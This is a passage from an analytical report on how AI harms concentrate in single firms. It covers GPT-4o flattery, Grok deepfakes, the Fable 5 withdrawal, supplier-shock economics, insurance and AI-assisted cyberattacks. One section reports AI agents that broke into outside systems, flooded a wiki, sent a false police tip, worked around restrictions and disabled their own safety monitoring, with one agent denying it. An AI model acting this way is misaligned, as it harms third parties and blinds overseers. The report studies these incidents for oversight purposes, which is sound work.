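Grok was also a small product, with less than 5% of assistant users in May 2026. If a firm that causes 5% of some harm increases its contribution fourteenfold, the total rises by 65%, almost three times as much as in the ChatGPT example. The formula with h doesn't cover this case because it applies only when every firm's harm varies by the same percentage. A small developer with few safeguards and a social network to distribute its product can do more damage than you would expect from its market share.

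### Did competition cause both failures?

The main objection to blaming these two firms is that competition pushes every developer toward the same mistakes. Developers need users, so they train models on what users like and release features before testing them properly. If OpenAI and xAI had been more careful, a rival might soon have made a similar mistake.

OpenAI's own explanation partly supports this. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it launched the update because users in the trial liked it. Any developer that judges updates by users' reactions faces the same temptation. xAI had commercial reasons too. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that X's head of product announced record engagement in early January, without mentioning the images, and that Musk praised the growth in users. Virginia's lawsuit alleges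 that the companies removed safeguards to promote a "lagging product" (OPB, *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers*, 2026). Gan's model, in which more rivals lead every laboratory to choose more speed, is consistent with this evidence.

Grok is also not the only source of sexual deepfakes. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that the problem of nonconsensual AI images on the platform extends far beyond Grok, and quotes a post asking readers whether they have ever wanted to see a neighbor without clothes. Regulators have responded with rules for the whole industry. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in December 2026, and in September Ofcom (2026) gave tech firms a few weeks to introduce measures against illegal intimate images.

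However, the same lawsuit describes the safeguards that Grok lacked as "industry-standard". If that is true, xAI's competitors kept those safeguards while competing for the same users. The claim comes from a plaintiff and no court has tested it, but the tiny safety team and the missing risk assessments make it more believable. At OpenAI, the testers' doubts gave the company a reason to wait, and its account mentions no rival's launch that forced it to go ahead. That omission is weaker evidence, since a company has little reason to admit to rushing.

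Competition may also have affected xAI more than its rivals because xAI was behind. Similarly, all carmakers faced the same oil price in 1974, but it affected General Motors differently from the others.

Steady competitive pressure also differs from a common shock, which makes firms fail at the same time. Suppose competition gives each of five developers a 20% chance a year of a launch like these, and their failures are otherwise independent. The industry can then expect one such launch a year, though each is still a firm-specific shock. Halving one developer's risk lowers the expected number only to 0.9, while a rule that halves everyone's risk lowers it to 0.5. If instead one reckless developer has a 60% chance and the other four have 10% each, the expected number is still one. But halving the reckless developer's risk lowers it to 0.7, while halving the risk of all four others lowers it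 only to 0.8.

Grok's record fits the second case better, and GPT-4o's fits the first. Two episodes are too few to support a confident conclusion, particularly since each became famous because it happened at a single company, and a failure that many developers shared might never have become a scandal. The American lawsuits could provide better evidence if they bring out internal documents about why Grok lacked safeguards and whether its managers were watching competitors.

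## The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nineteen days. This shock came from outside the developer, whereas ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's images began with decisions inside OpenAI and xAI. It is also the best recent example of many customers suddenly losing the same AI supplier at the same time. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Conner (2026) argues that the United States now has a de facto licensing system for AI models, under a framework that the Trump administration has kept from the public. The action against Anthropic did much to create that system, according to Conner's earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

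### Nineteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to The Next Web, it was the first publicly available model in Mythos, the company's most capable class. A restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, was available to far fewer customers. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter about both models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required a license before any foreign person could access either one. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

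The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the method could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had found only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate.

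On 26 June the government let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter against the reported method. Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organizations.

Gabaix counts government policy as a common shock, but this order applied to one company, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict rival models with similar hacking abilities. The effects still spread to OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. The government approved a broad launch about two weeks later, so during the last days of the withdrawal, most customers looking for a replacement couldn't get OpenAI's newest model either.

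### Who lost access, and where they went

Far fewer people had probably used Fable 5 than the "hundreds of millions of people" Anthropic said it was deployed to. Claude had about 245 million monthly users in total, Fable 5 had been out for three days, and Anthropic's introductory offer was for paying subscribers.

Every other Claude model kept working, so most customers lost only the improvement of Fable 5 over the older Opus 4.8. They could also switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cost $5 per million tokens of input and $30 per million of output, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. Organizations that used Mythos 5 to find security flaws may have had a harder time replacing it. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) includes the reaction that allied governments had lost a model important to their security. There are no public data on how they coped.

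There is some evidence that users switched to other developers' models, but it is hard to interpret. On the model marketplace OpenRouter, total weekly traffic grew from about 24 trillion tokens at the start of June to 32 trillion in the second half of the month, while Anthropic's share fell and that of Z.ai's GLM models rose. However, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in the week after the withdrawal, which would have attracted customers anyway. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* reports that MiniMax M3, another open-weight Chinese model, became the third most popular model among Kilo's users on OpenRouter after the news broke. Kilo gives no ranking from before the withdrawal, and it had a reason to publicize the change because it offers M3 through its own service.

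Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the withdrawal, and then recovered, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a news article posted to the Link mailing list. The article gives no figure for the loss. Revenue was 47% higher in the third quarter than in the second, so any lasting damage was small compared with the company's growth.

Data from the payments company Ramp give a rough idea of Fable 5's importance after it returned. Ramp estimates model use from the bills of 70,000 businesses, according to the AI blogger Willison. Tunguz reports that a month after its launch, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of these businesses' Anthropic tokens and 11% of their spending on Anthropic models. In July as a whole, Opus 4.8 had the largest share of their spending, at 28%.

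Nobody appears to have published how many organizations lost access, how many hours of work they lost, what share switched to another developer or how many switched back. There is also no estimate of how many cyberattacks the withdrawal prevented. The withdrawal had an exact date, came without warning and hit one firm, so it is well suited to the kind of study Gabaix suggested. Economists could, for example, compare programmers who had been using Fable 5 with those who had been using GPT-5.5. But the model was only three days old and had hardly had time to become essential to anyone, so even from a good study, economists would learn little about the effects of losing a model that companies had relied on for a year.

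### How a supplier's trouble spreads

*The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard economic account of such dependence. In its model, industries buy from one another. When a supplier becomes less productive, its prices rise, which raises costs for its customers and then for their customers. Independent shocks average out as the number of industries grows if all industries are about equally important as suppliers, but shocks to a supplier that many industries depend on don't average out.

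Suppose a thousand equal firms produce all of a country's final output, and each firm's productivity varies independently by 10% a year. Together these shocks make output vary by 10%/√1,000, or about 0.3%. If every firm also spends 5% of its revenue on the same AI supplier, whose productivity also varies by 10%, that supplier alone makes output vary by 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. This is more than the thousand firms' own shocks combined.

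Acemoglu and colleagues also showed that it matters who supplies the important suppliers. A software company may depend on the programming tool Cursor, which depends on Anthropic, which depends on Amazon's and Google's data centers. A problem at Amazon can therefore reach a company that never bought anything from it. In data on American industries, these indirect links were so unequal that dividing the economy into a hundred times as many industries would cut volatility by half at most. If all industries were equally important as suppliers, volatility would fall by 90%.

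In this model, a supplier's sales reflect both its direct and indirect customers. Its sales are therefore enough to predict the effect of a small shock using Hulten's theorem, which is Gabaix's reason for weighting firms by their sales.

The theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which prices reflect what one more unit of a product is worth to its buyers. If a supplier with $50 billion in sales produces 1% less from the same resources, the economy loses about $500 million of output. Buyers and suppliers will adjust their plans, but small adjustments gain or lose them very little because their original plans were already the best they could choose. For a small shock, the loss is therefore the same whether the supplier sells one essential product to hospitals or many different souvenirs to tourists.

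The theorem gives a very small estimate for Fable 5. If the model brought in 11% of Anthropic's $65 billion annual run rate, its sales were about $7 billion a year, or 0.02% of American GDP, and about $370 million over nineteen days. This is only a rough guide, since many customers are abroad and the 11% figure is from July. More importantly, the theorem is meant for small shocks, and the withdrawal removed the whole product.

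### When substitutes are poor

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extended Hulten's theorem to larger shocks. As a shock grows, a supplier's share of spending falls if buyers can easily use something else. But if they cannot do without the product, they bid up its price, so the supplier's share rises and each further loss does more damage than the one before. Baqaee and Farhi calculated that this effect roughly tripled the damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s.

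Take a company that spends 5% of its costs on AI and 95% on staff and everything else. Let x be the amount of AI it can still get, with 1 as the normal amount, while its other resources stay the same. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 2, which means easy substitution, and with 0.5, which means hard substitution, the company's output is

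easy: (0.95 + 0.05√x)²  hard: 1 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05/x)

Both formulas give an output of 1 when x is 1. The table shows how much output the company loses as its supply of AI shrinks.

| Cut in AI supply | Hulten's approximation | Easy substitution | Hard substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 31% |
| 100% | 5% | 9.8% | 100% |

The ease of substitution makes almost no difference to the damage from a 1% cut, as Hulten's theorem predicts, but it determines whether a company has a bad month or stops working after a complete loss. An advertising agency whose staff can write their own copy belongs in the third column. A bank belongs in the fourth if it must by law screen payments before processing them and its only screening system runs on one model. The two companies may pay the AI supplier the same amount, so the supplier's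 sales are a poor measure of the damage from a sudden withdrawal.

Most of Fable 5's customers had good substitutes, such as Opus 4.8. An order covering every Claude model would have been a much harder test of whether customers could cope. The time available to switch also matters, because a company that can change suppliers in three months may be unable to do so in ninety minutes.

Withdrawing a model also removes less danger when people can easily switch to another. If GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws, as Anthropic said, attackers could switch to it as easily as everyone else. A withdrawal reduces danger the most when no other model can do the same things, but legitimate users also lose the most in that case.

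### Backups that work only on paper

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes that financial firms sort their AI systems by how well the firm could manage without them. For some systems, a firm can switch to another model or use a slower method, such as having staff answer customers' questions. Shelby calls a system "irreducible" if the service can't continue without the model.

A system can become irreducible without anyone deciding that it should. In one of Shelby's examples, a bank starts monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model instead of fixed rules, then scraps the rules. In another, a firm saves money by gradually cutting the staff who could take over from its customer-service chatbot, but its emergency plan still lists them as the backup. Shelby argues that a fallback counts only if the firm pays for it and practices using it.

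These firms move from the easy-substitution case in the example above to the hard one while spending the same amount on AI. The better a model works, the more tempted firms are to get rid of the alternative. The mild consequences of losing a three-day-old model are therefore weak evidence about the effects of future withdrawals.

### Faults that nobody notices

The loss of a supplier is at least obvious. Anthropic's customers knew on the evening of 12 June that Fable 5 was gone, and those with a backup could use it. A hidden fault does not trigger any alarm designed to detect outages, because the model keeps answering on time and in the right format while more of its answers are wrong. Shelby describes, for example, a credit-scoring model that becomes less accurate as a bank attracts new kinds of customers.

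Suppose a thousand firms each use the same model for a thousand yes-or-no decisions a day. An update makes an extra 1% of the decisions wrong, and nobody notices for 60 days, which adds up to 600,000 extra wrong decisions. A backup model would have prevented none of them, because the main model never stopped.

A second model that checks every decision could help, but only if it makes different mistakes. It would miss 30,000 of the 600,000 errors if it were independently wrong 5% of the time, but 300,000 if it shared so many of the first model's weaknesses that it was wrong in half of these cases.

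Models from different developers seem to share many weaknesses, as Kim and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* later found with forecasts. A hospital that switches to another developer's model because its current one gives wrong information about a drug may find that the new model makes the same mistake.

These studies measure the models' lasting mistakes, though, not faults that one company introduces with an update. OpenAI's own reward signal made GPT-4o flatter users more, so a customer who moved to Claude that weekend would probably have escaped the change. Switching works well for a fault peculiar to one developer, once someone has found it, but does little about mistakes that come from training data and methods the whole industry shares.

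### What insurers can and cannot cover

Insurers have a financial reason to distinguish separate accidents from shared ones. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it can expect to pay $100 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $10 million, and can set its prices with some confidence. If all 10,000 customers rely on one model and claim only when it fails, the expected payment is still $100 million, but the insurer now has a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion. The standard deviation is about $1 billion, a hundred times as large.

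*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Several products covered false statements by a model, which usually harm one customer at a time. None of the products publicly offered to cover losses across many insured firms from a single model provider's failure. Leung and colleagues explain that these losses would arrive together and have no clear upper limit, and that customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover them. They relied on public descriptions, so private contracts may differ.

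The paper lists a regulator pulling a model from the market as one of the triggers. Its revised version is dated 12 June 2026, the day of the order against Anthropic.

Leung and colleagues also compare possible solutions. Model providers already promise to cover some of their customers' legal costs, mostly over copyright, and firms can buy from more than one provider. Groups of similar firms could pool their losses. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after a defined event such as a long outage, but nobody has found a trigger that reliably matches the losses. For example, a bond that paid out whenever a leading model was suspended would have paid out for the Fable 5 withdrawal, which had no measured losses. Governments could cover the worst cases, as the United States does for terrorism, though Leung and colleagues doubt that governments will do so before a disaster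 forces them to.

Many insurers may already be exposed to this risk without having charged for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. In surveys it cites, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of overseeing autonomous agents. The paper advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses from the failure of a model provider, which would leave their customers to bear those losses.

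The report estimates that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, which is a measure of market concentration. Its warning that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of GDP is a worst-case scenario, in which insurers suddenly withdraw coverage and the economy slows, much as construction and aviation stalled after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The report gives no probability for this scenario, so it isn't a forecast. The report's lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, which benefits if businesses take the danger seriously.

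### What financial regulators worry about

British regulators treat dependence on model providers much as they treat dependence on cloud companies. Shelby reports that in a 2024 survey, about three-quarters of financial firms in Britain were already using AI, and foundation models made up about a sixth of the uses. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that relying on a few outside suppliers of models and infrastructure could create systemic risk. If a supplier's failure would threaten the stability of the financial system, the Treasury can designate it a "critical third party", which brings it under direct supervision. Shelby expected large AI and cloud providers to be among those designated.

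This kind of supervision addresses a problem that individual firms cannot solve. Each bank can list its own suppliers, but it cannot see how many other banks have chosen the same model as their backup. If they all switch to that model on the same day, its provider may not have enough capacity.

Two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), analyze this problem mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper that gives only their own views. They consider a large group of AI agents built on one foundation model. Adding more agents averages out their separate errors but does not reduce the risk from the shared model. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this remaining risk, and that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance.

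They call all their numbers illustrative and leave it to others to fit the model to real data. The conclusion about monitoring also depends on the assumption that no review can stop an irreversible action before it happens. That assumption fits an agent that sends payments instantly, but not a bank that holds large transfers for an hour so that a person can check them.

The benefit of spreading financial firms across several models depends on how similar those models are. By the formula for correlated harms, moving from one provider to three equal ones would reduce the standard deviation of total harm by 42% if the providers' failures were independent. If their correlation were 0.75, close to that of the forecasting errors, the reduction would be only 9%.

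## AI agents that overstepped inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during training and testing. Unlike ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's images, which reached people through products, these break-ins happened inside the developers' own operations, so withdrawing a product would not have stopped them. The break-ins did little direct damage, but they were near misses for the kind of harm that a single failure at any firm is enough to cause.

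### What the agents did

On 18 June an OpenAI model got into four Australian government systems without a private account or password, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). One was a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

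OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, about two months after it happened, while reviewing old training and testing records. A July incident, in which its agents escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, had prompted the review. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes that incident. On 10 September OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. The agency that received it read it the next day but did not contact OpenAI until 22 September. Of the 96 days between the breach and that first contact, OpenAI took about 58 to notice and 26 to send the email, and the government took 12 to respond. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

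In another case, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). Outsiders told the public about the posts before OpenAI did. OpenAI said in a statement that it had known about the posts but considered them similar to misbehavior it had already described, and that its disclosure practices needed to expand (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

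Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident to the EU's AI Office, and two days for the most severe. OpenAI took 26 days in the Australian case, which would have missed both deadlines.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). These two cases are arguably more worrying than the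 break-ins, because OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch other misbehavior.

Anthropic had similar incidents. In July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during hacking tests, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September. In all four, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. The fourth case dated from January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records of Claude's work, missed the relevant ones. A later search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

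In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases in which Claude had acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

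The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also overstepped in AISI's testing. That evaluation started on 25 July, and AISI told OpenAI about the problem nine days later, on 3 August.

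### One firm's fault or a shared one

Much of this looks like a shared problem. Agents from both companies overstepped within a few months of each other, and AISI saw this in both companies' models. The setup error was only partly Anthropic's, since one outside partner had built all four tests in which Claude broke into other systems. A partner that builds tests for several developers could pass the same error to all of them.

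As with the incident databases, counts of these cases partly reflect how much each company discloses. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, found 24 incidents in public documents for its list *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Anthropic's reports on its models were the source of 21, and an OpenAI blog post was the source of the other three. Google and Meta have no public incidents on the list, but that is weak evidence that their agents behave better. The list also includes two incidents shared anonymously by companies that took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Those companies were Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the anonymous incidents could have come from Google or Meta.

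An agent also does not need to be especially capable to overstep. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and many developers now have comparable models. However, only a few firms have models that might do catastrophic damage this way, for example by evading their developers' attempts to shut them down.

Both developers changed how they test. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic built a filter that blocks an action and alerts a person when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets online. After the website incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually look for ways out. It can also stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*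 (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests.

Each organization could make these changes on its own, but they would not fully solve the problem. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, so a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic points out that in the four incidents Claude stuck to its assigned exercise, never tried to hide its actions and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic considers such incidents unlikely in ordinary use.

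### Low risk because the models are still limited

Anthropic's August risk report concluded that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right. But in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

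Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing, and the criticism is severe enough that the veto right probably didn't soften the review much.

Whether the risk stays low depends partly on why it is low now. If a company's safeguards are the reason, they may also work on somewhat better models, but if the models can't do enough damage yet, the risk will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too.

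That change may already be under way. In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR had more access this time, but the public saw less of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

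Even with full access, outsiders would have trouble measuring the risk. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for finding out whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or just taught them to score well on them.

### Two pauses

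OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It made the training changes described above and has since resumed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its trained parameters from theft.

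Anthropic continued its other research. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. There is no public evidence either way. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. Such disclosures would show whether Anthropic had slowed down or had only moved its chips to another stage of training.

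Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. If AI reaches a dangerous level after six more generations of Claude, as Häggström supposes, the waits would add up to twelve weeks at most.

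### Why six weeks might buy only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the model's estimate is probably slightly low. The table compares it with other estimates from the group's forecasting model and a rough estimate for a cap on computing power.

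| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
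| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year |

The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. They explain that the waits have a limited effect because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The cap, proposed by Larsen and Dean, would take away computing power that the research needs. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, so a 15% cap would cut that by about three-quarters.

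The central assumption behind the two to three days is that Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks. A simplified calculation, not the group's own, shows how this shrinks the delay. Let 1 be the speed of research without help from AI. The postponed model would have made research faster for 42 days, and the company makes up the lost work later, when research is faster still:

delay in days = 42 × (speed with the new model − speed with the old one) ÷ speed when catching up

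METR estimated that Anthropic's progress in October was about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI made research about 1.7 times as fast. If the new model would have raised that to 2, and research reaches a speed of 5 by the time Anthropic catches up, the delay is 42 × (2 − 1.7) ÷ 5, or about 2.5 days. If research never gets faster than 2, the delay is 6.3 days. If the new model would have doubled the speed to 3.4, and research reaches 5 by the time Anthropic catches up, the delay is about 14 days.

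The delay could be the full six weeks if dangerous capabilities require the postponed training run and no other research can produce them sooner. So the estimate depends mostly on whether progress is limited by research, which continued, or by pretraining, which was paused. Most of these assumptions give a delay of days or a couple of weeks. Two to three days is plausible but near the low end, and the delay could have been even shorter if Anthropic used the time to speed up other work.

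The delay was also for extra work on security and alignment, which the number of days doesn't measure. If that work halved Anthropic's own risk, the total in the earlier example of five developers with a 1% yearly risk each would fall from 4.9% to 4.4%, even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day as before. Nobody has published an estimate of how much safer the six weeks made Anthropic's next model.

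### Why preventing harm takes more than one firm

A single developer can cause a catastrophe, but it can prevent only those that would have started with it. OpenAI could have prevented the Australian breach by keeping its agent off the internet, but it could not have stopped Anthropic's Claude from sending the police a false tip.

The same limit applies if the leading developer slows down alone, because it can postpone the first dangerous model anywhere by no more than its lead over the next developer. Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A developer with a three-month lead that stopped for a year would postpone the first dangerous model by three months. If all the American developers stopped for a year, a Chinese developer might build one after six to twelve months. A developer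 that isn't in the lead would not postpone it at all by stopping alone.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that one company can still reduce everyone's risk by setting an example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy its published safety methods. Amodei also asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an interest in this being true, but competition for staff could plausibly spread safety practices.

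It is less clear that rivals will copy a slowdown, which demands a larger sacrifice. When Amodei called for one in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI*, but agreeing required little of them. OpenAI did pause later that month, but it did so because one of its own models had got online. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone down together.

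Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time is needed to make advanced AI safe. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small and that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. If a few extra months are enough, the leading developers might manage the delay among themselves, but even all the American developers together could not provide many years.

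Another reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrates the argument that a careful developer should not stop alone. In the reader's example, AI development has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% if someone else does. If Anthropic stopped and the other developer took the lead, the chance of disaster would double from 20% to 40%. The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful, which METR's review does little to establish, and on the rival not slowing down too. Any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can use the same argument to keep going.

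## The AI-assisted cyberattacks of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, hackers used AI agents to break into companies and government agencies around the world, often with cheap open-weight models or access from illegal resellers. These attacks are the best evidence against the idea that a few firms account for most of the risk from AI. When OpenAI or Anthropic refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can switch to a model that nobody can turn off. There are also many attackers. If fifty groups each did the same amount of damage, h would be only 0.14.

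### What the authorities reported

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed programs that let an AI model carry out a series of hacking steps on its own. Security teams had originally built these programs to test their own defenses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, largely because attackers could combine these programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Such resellers sell access to closed models without the developer's permission. The NCSC added that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

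The NCSC has a fairly good basis for attributing these attacks to AI, because the programs generate a lot of conspicuous activity. Investigators who rely on that activity probably miss quieter uses of AI, and some of the rise may be due to investigators learning what to look for. The agency did not say how many attacks there were.

Its assessment also seems to conflict with what officials had said three weeks earlier. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were fixing record numbers of flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Both statements can be true if hackers who used to work by hand switched to AI, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks without raising the total. News of break-ins may also have taken a few weeks to reach the agency.

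Japan has an actual count, because companies there must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovery. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. From April to June it had received fewer than 200 a month, or under seven a day. The total from April to mid-October was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in all of the previous fiscal year.

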